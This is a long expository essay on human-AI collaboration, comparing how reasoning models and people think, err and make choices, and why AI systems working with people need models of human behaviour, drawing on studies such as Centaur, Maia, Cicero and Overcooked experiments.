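In the enzyme case, people and machines contributed different things. A person can also improve a machine's answers when both do the same task, even if the person is worse on average. This works only if they make mistakes on different cases and someone can tell which of them to trust in each case.

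Suppose a machine and a nurse each assess 100 hospital patients. For 80 of them, the chart contains everything that matters. For the other 20, the correct assessment depends on something the nurse has seen at the bedside.

| Patients | Number | Machine right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart is enough | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Bedside fact matters | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The machine is better overall. A team that follows the machine on the first group and the nurse on the second gets 76 + 16 = 92 right. If it does the reverse, it gets only 60 + 4 = 64. In general, if the team recognises which group a patient belongs to with probability q, its expected score is

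92q + 64(1 − q) = 64 + 28q.

The team beats the machine's score of 80 only if q is more than 16/28, or about 57%. If the team picks at random, it scores 78 and would do better to leave the nurse out. If the nurse were right only about patients whom the machine also judged correctly, the team could not score above 80 even if it always picked the better judgment.

Many teams fail to meet these conditions. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the machine and to worsen them when the machine was better, probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the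 machine. The experiments used systems that are now old, but the arithmetic of the nurse example applies to any machine.

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors would have done better by trusting the model more, but they also had little to add, because they couldn't examine the patients or talk to a nurse.

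Results have been better where clinicians see real patients. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The software interrupted clinicians only when it detected a serious problem, so they did not have to decide when to consult it. The study did not test the software alone, so it does not show whether clinicians using the software did better than the software would have done without them.

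METR's first trial suggests that it is hard to know whom to trust. The developers had hours of experience with the tools and still believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR also surveys people about the value of AI tools, because surveys are cheap, but warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. A team has a better basis for deciding whom to trust if it records who was right on which kind of case.

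### How far records and sensors can close the gap

The human advantage in knowledge may shrink even if machine reasoning doesn't improve. A camera over the hospital bed could have recorded the hidden tablets. Interviews can turn unwritten rules into a prompt, as in the protein study. A harness can also store notes about an organisation and add them to the model's input each time. METR's outside contractors were much slower than its maintainers at fixing the same code, which shows how valuable familiarity can be. A company loses this familiarity when an employee leaves, but it can keep a machine's notes and copy them for every new agent.

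This argument is strong for stable facts that people are willing to share. It is weaker for facts that change quickly or rarely matter, because recording them all can take more effort than it is worth. A camera collects far more than anyone would think to write down, but a person or machine still has to recognise what matters. People will keep their advantage in bodily skill as long as robots are clumsy.

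Knowledge that people choose to withhold is the hardest for machines to obtain. The patient with the tissue was hiding his tablets on purpose, and he might hide them better if a camera were watching. He may tell a nurse he trusts, but only if she keeps it off the chart. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans private, as do researchers who fear losing credit. Mestre says he will stop using Claude and is trying to move his work to open-source models. Better technology could make his next unpublished result easier for a machine to use, but only if he gives the machine access to it.

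## How far machine reasoning resembles human reasoning

A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can both work out that 47 × 86 is 4,042. The child takes longer over this than over 20 × 30 and sometimes forgets to carry a digit, while the calculator does both equally quickly and doesn't make that mistake. So two reasoners can give the same answers but differ in the errors they make and in which problems take them more effort. Even if their errors and effort match, their inner processes may differ. For example, a table of every answer a class had ever written down would reproduce the children's mistakes without doing any arithmetic.

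These differences hardly matter to someone who only wants the result, but they matter to anyone who uses a machine as a human model, which is a formal or learned description that predicts what people will think, choose or do. For example, an exam board might try new questions on a language model instead of 500 pupils to find out which ones pupils will get wrong. A model that answers everything correctly is no help with this, but one that makes pupils' typical mistakes is useful for questions like those the board has already checked it on. If it also makes those mistakes for the same reasons as pupils, the board has grounds to trust it on a new kind of question.

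### Thinking time and the length of the chain

Reasoning models tend to take longer on the problems that take people longer, although nobody trains them to. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported this in November 2025 in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, people and models worked on seven types of problem. The researchers timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on how much reasoning it does. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

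Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report how closely the time people take on problems correlates with the length of the reasoning chains from DeepSeek's R1. Within one type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in human time (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Across types it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

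The simplest explanation is that some problems take any solver more steps. Adding three numbers, for example, takes more work than adding two. Hu and Wang summarise letters to the journal in which critics made related points. Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose behaviour can be correlated although they work differently. Vankov and colleagues changed a model's effort setting and found that accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. They also noted that models write at length even about 2 + 2, which suggests a learned habit of wordiness. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a real regularity in how people and models respond to a problem's demands, and that it doesn't require them to take the same steps.

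Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on the model's effort setting. They ran two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss on six of the seven problem types at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across types stayed at about 0.89. They conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, and that the setting acts only as an upper limit.

But the setting also barely changed how much the models wrote, especially on arithmetic. By Hu and Wang's own standard, an unchanged match is uninformative in such cases. The statistics were also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it made one, and the conventional threshold for moderate evidence is 3. The study also left out ARC puzzles, where the setting does matter. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf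 and colleagues (2026) found that the larger gpt-oss model solved 25% of ARC puzzles at low effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high. Repeating the comparison on those puzzles would be a much better test.

The arithmetic results in the same study are more informative. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as sums with and without a carry, and the models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. A carry reliably slowed people down when the sum was written in digits but not in words, and the larger model showed the same asymmetry. A general habit of wordiness would not produce this pattern. Imitating a reasoning model's style isn't enough to produce the match. In earlier work that Hu and Wang describe, models that learned to copy reasoning models' chains had an average correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied.

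People and models may respond differently to problems that both find hard. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed published data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because some people gave up early, whereas the models' reasoning chains were longer when they failed. A long attempt therefore suggests that a model is struggling, but often does not mean that a person is.

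This contrast is not universal. When Wang separately analysed problems about relations between objects, successful attempts were longer for both people and models, although each model made only five to eight errors. The data contain only one attempt by each model at each problem, so they can't show that a given model writes more when it fails. The agreement about difficulty was also weak on ARC puzzles, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

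In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) studied problems that require a plausible explanation of some facts. The difficulty of these problems can't be determined from their logical form, so a model has fewer superficial cues for deciding how much to write. The models' effort still matched people's, and more closely when the software let the models explore several lines of reasoning. Models and people also tended to make similar errors.

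### The same mistakes on ARC puzzles

A wrong answer can reveal more about reasoning than a right one, because there are many ways to be wrong. LeGris and colleagues collected thousands of wrong grids that people and two reasoning models gave as answers to puzzles, and tried to find a rule behind each. They had a language model propose changes to a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and kept an altered program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid.

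In one puzzle, for instance, the correct rule is to colour the odd one out red and every other shape blue. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so people who used it probably stopped checking too early.

The method explained 49% of the human errors it was tried on and 51% to 63% of the machine errors, depending on the model and its effort setting. Both people and machines tended to follow rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both was to tie the rule to the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This made up 45% of the explained human errors and 43% to 64% of the explained machine errors. More reasoning effort made the machines' mistaken rules less simple. At low effort, the programs behind gpt-oss's errors were 29% shorter than programs the same procedure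 fitted to correct answers, and at high effort, 19% shorter.

But people and machines often failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between human and machine success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. When they made errors, people more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring, while machines more often brought in arithmetic that the puzzle didn't call for. A classifier could use such cues to tell human errors from those of the weaker model settings, but not reliably from those of settings that outperformed people.

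The fitted programs are only possible explanations. A typical error had two different programs that reproduced it. The method searches only for rules close to the correct one, so it doesn't show what caused the errors it failed to explain. It also describes the rule someone ended up with, not how they found it. Even so, models like these would be a poor guide to which ARC puzzles people find hard and a somewhat better guide to the kind of mistake people make.

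### Biases in beliefs and preferences

Economists distinguish errors of belief, such as misjudging a probability, from preferences that break the standard rules of rational choice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic questions of both kinds to four families of language models. In one, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Someone who has instead received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain amount in the first case and gamble in the second.

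More advanced models answered belief questions more rationally and preference questions more like humans. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, and the older Claude 2 did so on one.

The same split appeared in a forecasting task. The models saw a series of numbers in which each value depends partly on the one before:

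xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + random noise.

If the correlation between successive values, ρ, is 0.5 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast for the next one is 5 above average. People tend to forecast as if ρ were larger than it is, perhaps 0.8, so they expect the series to stay high for longer than it is likely to. Smaller models made this mistake too, but larger ones mostly avoided it.

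Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding statistical regularities, and that training on human ratings makes them share human preferences, but they didn't test either explanation. The questions are also famous, so the training data may include both the correct answers and the typical human ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. The split is still a useful warning that a model can be a reasonable stand-in for investors' attitudes to risk but a bad one for their mistakes about probability.

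Newer evidence also shows that models avoid some human errors in causal reasoning. Suppose the grass is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, but people lower their estimate too little. According to *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, most models don't share this bias and follow rules more strictly than people, who seem to allow for causes that nobody mentioned. Allowing for them may sometimes be an advantage, since real situations usually have other causes.

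Deliberation can reduce a model's biases, but it is expensive. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how the presentation of options, such as which one is the default, affects a model's choices. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive, but only to about the human level. When there was a default option, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort for GPT-5, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much.

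### Chains of thought and human commentary

Psychologists often study reasoning by asking people to think aloud. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a study that compared 171,485 chains of thought from 17 openly available models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The researchers marked which of 28 elements of reasoning each passage contained, such as setting a goal, breaking a problem into parts or noticing uncertainty.

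On well-defined problems, the models used a fairly wide range of these elements. On open-ended ones, such as moral dilemmas, they mostly reasoned forward from the given facts, one step at a time. Successful solutions to those problems tended to work backwards from the goal, reframe the question or organise it into levels, which people did far more often than the models. On a checkerboard problem, one person needed only a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek's R1 listed coordinates one by one and switched between hypotheses for over 7,000 tokens before it reached a similar abstraction.

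Fifty-four recordings are a small sample for such a wide range of tasks. People who think aloud also know that someone is listening, so they may explain their strategy more than they would in private. And a model's chain of thought may not record the computation that produced its answer. According to The Decoder, a team at Arizona State University argues that developers should treat the intermediate text purely as a tool for getting better answers. On that view, text that means nothing to a reader would be acceptable if it raised accuracy. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models and people write and talk differently about hard problems, but weaker evidence that they think differently.

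### Brain recordings

Researchers can compare brain activity with a model's internal states instead of relying on people's and models' accounts of their reasoning. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of people learning unfamiliar video games, in which they had to discover the rules and plan several moves ahead. Reasoning models came closest to how people behaved while discovering the games. The models' internal states also predicted brain activity about ten times as well as those of programs trained by reinforcement learning alone.

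Further tests showed that the match came from how the model represented the current state of the game, not from its planning or reasoning. So the model and the player may represent the game similarly but work out their next moves differently.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the brain-like parts of a language model are the parts it uses to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. They examined attention heads, small components that each draw information from selected earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-70B, the main model in the study, has 5,120 of them.

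The brain data came from electrodes on people's scalps. The researchers measured how much the brain signal differed between each pair of eight patterns. They did the same with the output of each head and gave a head a high score if its differences followed the human ones. Then they removed heads in order of this score and measured how the model's accuracy changed. For comparison, they also removed heads in order of two scores that don't depend on brain data. These are the average results for 17 models.

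| Heads removed first | Largest loss of accuracy beyond removing random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain signal | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Brain-like heads therefore helped, but far less than the heads that mattered most. A head's similarity to the brain was almost uncorrelated with its importance for the answer, with an average rank correlation of 0.02. One group of heads attended to the odd element in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA, as people's eyes do. Removing that group did less damage than removing heads at random.

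Some brain-like heads could matter more than this suggests if other heads can do the same job when they are removed. The brain score is a coarse measure, since eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare. More importantly, the models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberation. Still, its results fit the video-game study's finding that models resemble people more in how they take in a problem than in how they solve it. A good match with brain activity is not enough to show that a model reasons as people do.

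### Centaur, a model trained on human experiments

Most of these comparisons use models that were not built to imitate people in experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur for that purpose and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, along with the instructions and what each person saw. They wrote all of this out as text and trained a version of Meta's Llama to predict each choice.

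The main measure of success was the average of

−ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower is better. A model that gave that choice an 80% chance scores 0.22, and one that gave it 50% scores 0.69. This rewards a model for predicting mistakes as well as correct answers. Centaur did better than the original Llama and better than several models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen and did well on some new tasks.

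Centaur could also predict response times, although it had learned only from choices. People usually take longer when several options seem about equally good, so the researchers used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to measure difficulty. An even split between two options gives the largest spread, 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47 bits. A statistical analysis of nearly four million response times explained 87% of the variation with Centaur's measure, 77% with the psychologists' models and 75% with the original Llama. Stable differences between people or experiments can account for part of each figure, so the improvement of about ten points is better evidence about Centaur than the 87% is.

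This result also bears on the cost-of-thinking studies. Centaur predicts choices without a chain of thought, so a model can predict how long people will think without going through similar steps.

Researchers at Zhejiang University argue that Centaur may rely on patterns in the data instead of understanding the tasks. *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that they altered the text of four tasks in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J.

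Without the instructions, or with false ones, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it beat them on two. If it had depended on the instructions, deleting them should have ruined its predictions, and the false ones should have made it answer J every time. It predicted best with the original text, so the instructions made some difference.

The deletions are the stronger part of the critique. Centaur can apparently predict a good deal from habits such as repeating or alternating choices, without information about what the choices involve. People do have these habits, so the predictions still count as successful, but they don't explain how anyone weighs the options.

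The test with the false instruction is less convincing. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions, and the altered text still contained earlier answers from someone who was plainly ignoring the instruction. A good model should predict that this person will keep ignoring it. A fairer test would give the new instruction to real participants and check whether Centaur's predictions change as their behaviour does.

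Centaur may be good enough for forecasting choices in an experiment much like the 160 in the dataset, regardless of how it works. The critique matters more when the instructions or incentives change, because habits of repeating or alternating won't predict how people will respond to the change.

### What machine builders have borrowed

Machines can benefit from human methods without resembling people in every respect. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) examines four habits of expert human problem-solvers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The study used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 43 from 2, 5 and 9, for example, a player can work backwards by noticing that 43 + 2 is 45, which is 5 × 9.

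Two small models of similar size went through the same reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy while Meta's Llama reached about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed some of the habits, especially checking and backtracking, and Llama showed few. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of the habits before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. At least in this game, the habits apparently mattered more than the correctness of the examples, perhaps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

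Prompts can supply some of the same structure without training. The Decoder reports that researchers in the study of 171,485 chains turned successful reasoning patterns into instructions, such as selecting the relevant facts before drawing conclusions. Accuracy on some open-ended problems rose by up to 60%. Weaker models often did worse with the instructions, so a model apparently has to be fairly capable to benefit from them.

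Theories of human reasoning can also guide the design of a network. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, built a tiny network with an "intuition" path and a separate "deliberation" path, based on a psychological theory that people first imagine one situation and then look for counterexamples. The network predicted how often people choose each of nine responses to 64 logic problems. On problems left out of training, the deliberation path's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with human responses, compared with 0.73 for the intuition path. But the deliberation path also had nearly three times as many weights, and its lead over an ordinary network was not statistically reliable. A small, inspectable network can therefore predict people's answers fairly well, but this result is weak evidence for the theory behind the design.

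People may also have something to teach machines about when to stop. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where more thought was more likely to improve the move, and strong players did this more than weak ones. The corresponding rule for a machine is to continue only while

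expected gain in accuracy × value of a right answer > cost of further reasoning.

If a right answer is worth $10 and another 1,000 tokens cost 5 cents, continuing pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point.

The hard part is estimating that gain before doing the work. The models' failed attempts at ARC puzzles tended to be the long ones, so a long chain is not itself a reason to continue. Wang also found that, at equal length, failed chains on ARC puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", and failed chains on the relational problems repeated themselves more. Software could watch for these possible warning signs and stop the attempt or start a new one, though it would also cut off some attempts that were about to succeed. People in the same data who gave up early faced the same trade-off, and some probably quit puzzles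 they could have solved.

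## Why a better reasoner still needs a model of people

A machine that works with people often has to predict what they will do, though it doesn't have to think like them. Suppose a machine and a person have to choose between two meeting places and can't talk beforehand. They earn 10 points if they meet at A, 6 if they meet at B, and nothing if they miss each other. A is the better place to meet, but this person goes to B 70% of the time out of habit.

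If a machine assumes its partner is ideal, it goes to A and earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average. If it predicts what the person is likely to do, it goes to B and earns 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If it could predict her choice each day, it would earn 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. Thinking harder about the two payoffs wouldn't help, because that would only confirm that A's is higher.

When a machine acts among people, its results depend partly on what they do, and it has to predict their behavior to choose its best action. People depart from ideal choices in regular ways, so working out what they ought to do is not enough to predict what they will do. Better reasoning about the task therefore doesn't remove the need to predict the people involved. Talking to them beforehand helps, but the machine still has to judge whether they will do as they agreed.

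### Where ideal play is safe

A program can do without a model of people in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. It can plan for a perfect opponent, and a weaker opponent can only improve its result. This is why chess and Go programs could surpass people without a model of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two small games. In the competitive one, the program picks a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative one, it aims for a shared result of 8, but the person errs and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

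The exception doesn't extend to competition among many players. In one well-known game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all name 0. But if a large group of ordinary players averages 30, the winning number is about 20, and a machine that names 0 loses to anyone who names 20.

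People also play differently when they know they are facing a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that, in this guessing game, the players who adapted their choices to language models were disproportionately strong strategic reasoners. A model of people built from games between humans could therefore mispredict those same people when a machine is also playing.

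### Cooking with a partner

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Both score 20 points per soup. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a network to imitate the players. One agent then learned to cook with this network as its partner. Other agents learned with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

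Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained on human data scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The others had learned routines that only a similar agent would follow. In a kitchen with two pots, for instance, they used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they went round in only one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

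A poor human model helped much less. In the two kitchens where both agents scored about the same, the imitation predicted real players poorly. In a simulated test, a planning program that relied on one imitation while cooking with another got stuck in loops. People also learned to work around the stubborn agents, which probably made the advantage of human data smaller than in simulation.

Cooking with an erratic partner may simply have made the agent more robust, whether or not that partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and later work partly supports it. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent without human data by pairing it with a varied set of partners, including early, unskilled versions of them. It did better with real people than an agent trained with an imitation of people. In 2025, Kunal Jha and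 colleagues trained agents by self-play on a huge variety of generated kitchens, and reported that these agents also outperformed rival methods when paired with people.

Training an agent with varied partners helps only if they cover what the person does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained by DeepMind's method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had been trying to maximise the score, so none of them preferred tomatoes. The paper proposes training with partners who have their own preferences, even ones that lower the score.

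Other successors concentrate on conventions, which work as long as both partners follow them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people. One agent, CoMeDi, scored higher in the ring-shaped kitchen than people do with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adapts to a new partner based on their play so far, without retraining. A machine can evidently do without recordings of people if its practice partners happen to cover the range of ways people play, but its designers need to know something about people to judge whether the partners cover that range.

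### Maia and Cicero

A chess program can beat people without predicting their moves, but it needs to predict them to give people a good game or anticipate their mistakes. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues published Maia, which uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They trained Maia to predict the next move in millions of online games between people, rather than to win. They made nine versions, each for players of a particular strength. At its best, Maia predicted slightly more than half of the moves people made. Much stronger programs matched fewer than half, because they were designed to find the best move.

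Allie, a successor to Maia presented in 2025 by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, predicts how long a person would think as well as which move they would make. It searches further ahead in positions where a person would slow down. Against players from near-beginners to masters, its strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 rating points. At that gap, the stronger side would expect to score about 57%. Another 2025 successor, Maia4All, adapts to an individual player's habits from about 20 games, while earlier methods needed thousands. In the meeting example, adapting to the individual is the step from 4.2 points towards 7.2.

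Diplomacy is a harder test, because seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Few players get far without allies. In 2021, researchers at Meta used only self-play to train an agent for a version of the game without negotiation. They found that its style was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Its play made sense only if the other players had learned the game the same way.

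Meta's 2022 Diplomacy-playing system, Cicero, combined planning with a model of human play and a language model trained on players' messages. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. A 2024 analysis by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it won mainly through strong tactics and was less persuasive than human players. Cicero is therefore better evidence for the value of predicting other players' orders than for the value of conversational skill.

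In 2025, Alexander Duffy and colleagues published a harness that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. Its games are between models, so they don't show whether newer models can deal with human allies.

### What a mistake reveals about a goal

A machine that can predict a person can meet her at B, but to help her it also needs to know what she wants. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe working this out as solving an equation. Preferences produce behaviour through beliefs, planning, attention and memory, and the observer has to work backwards from behaviour to preferences.

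If a person makes a mistake at any step between wanting something and acting, an observer can misread the result as what the person wanted. In one example, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. An observer who assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct must conclude either that the allergy is gone or that she wants to harm the patient. The sensible inference is that she doesn't know about the allergy.

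The usual way to allow for mistakes is the noisy-choice model:

P(option i) = exp(β × vᵢ) / sum over all options j of exp(β × vⱼ).

Here vᵢ is what option i is worth to the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always picks the best option if β is very large. Cicero's planner used a variant of this formula that also multiplied each option's weight by how often people choose it, so it favored a good move that many people play over a slightly better one that hardly anyone plays.

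A chess example shows why a model of people should allow for mistakes. Suppose a player can save her queen or leave it to be captured for nothing. Saving it is worth 1 if she wants to win and 0 if she wants to lose, perhaps to cheer up a child. Leaving it is worth the reverse. Before the move, an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that she wants to lose. She leaves the queen. If the observer assumes perfect play, he becomes certain that she wants to lose. If he instead assumes that she chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(β × value), with β = 3, then a player who wants to win makes this mistake about 5% of the time, and the probability that she wants to lose rises only to 17%.

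But the model treats every mistake as an independent random error, so regular errors mislead an observer who relies on it. If the player makes the same blunder three times, the observer's estimate rises to 99%, although she may have a habit of overlooking bishops that move backwards. The formula also cannot describe the person in the meeting example if A really is worth more to her. For any β above zero, it gives the more valuable option the higher probability, so an observer who sees her choose B 70% of the time must conclude that she values B more.

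### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

A better model of human error would seem to solve this, and enough observation ought to produce one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation isn't enough. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is for her in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

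π = p(R).

They grant the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Even then, very different pairs of p and R fit equally well. For the chess player, they include these:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Mostly well, with some typical blunders |
| To lose | Mostly badly, by the standard of that goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
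| Nothing | By fixed habit |

Every row predicts the same moves, so watching more games could not rule out any of them. But a machine designed to help would do opposite things in the first two cases.

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. The last two rows are among the simplest because they need little beyond the behaviour itself. The first row probably takes longer to describe, since it has to specify which of her moves are mistakes and how bad they are. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs, one in front of p and one in front of R.

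The claim that the sensible description is long rests on argument rather than proof, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". The comparison of lengths also depends somewhat on the programming language. The ambiguity between the first two rows is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on how "sensible" is defined.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and propose building some into the machine. A few might be enough, with data settling the rest.

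Researchers have tried several ways to model people. One is to specify particular biases, such as a tendency to look only a few steps ahead. Another is to start from the noisy-choice model and correct it using data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues found that learning how people plan from data could work better than assuming a wrong model, but the losses from the approximations that made learning possible outweighed the gains. Critch and Krueger mention a third approach, copying the way people infer each other's wishes.

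Asking a person what she wants is often the best practical way to find out. But her answer is also behaviour, which the machine has to interpret by assuming that people usually say what they want. That assumption is reasonable but can fail, since people's answers can change with the order of the questions.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models learn from an enormous record of people explaining and criticising each other, so they might absorb both a model of people and the assumptions people share. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles. In a typical problem, someone can take $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers knew how often people had picked each option.

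Reasoning step by step made GPT-4 Turbo better at working out the ideal choice between gambles, but hardly better at predicting which one a person would choose. The correlation between its predictions and the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while the correlation with people's actual choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

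Part of the contrast comes from the format. The model gave one definite answer per problem in each reasoning run, while the human figure was a proportion, which can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely. But the pattern was similar when the models had to predict proportions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

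People also overestimate how rational others are. Liu and colleagues reused an older experiment in which people saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each choice showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. People interpret such choices as if the chooser were almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. A simulated person who is too rational may therefore seem realistic to a human reader. This is a reason to test models of people against what people do instead of asking people whether the predictions look right.

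Newer tests mostly confirm that models are poor substitutes for people, but not always because they are too rational. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models as the participants in experiments on business decisions. The models made human-like errors, such as overreacting to noise in stable conditions, but on average came closer than people to the best decision. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) examined models' own choices and found reasoning models consistently more rational than non-reasoning ones. In strategic games, however, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models exaggerated human habits. After losing at rock-paper-scissors, many models made the same kind of switch more than 60% of the time, whereas people's reactions varied.

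The most detailed recent test is by Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, who gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product. They varied the context, because people seem to care more about quality when a purchase feels like a treat and more about price when it feels like a chore. In the theory they test, a jar of jam is worth

(weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price),

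and the context changes the two weights. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, on average more than twice as often. But in only 26% of the combinations of model and context did both weights move the way the theory says they do in people. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably make the models more human.

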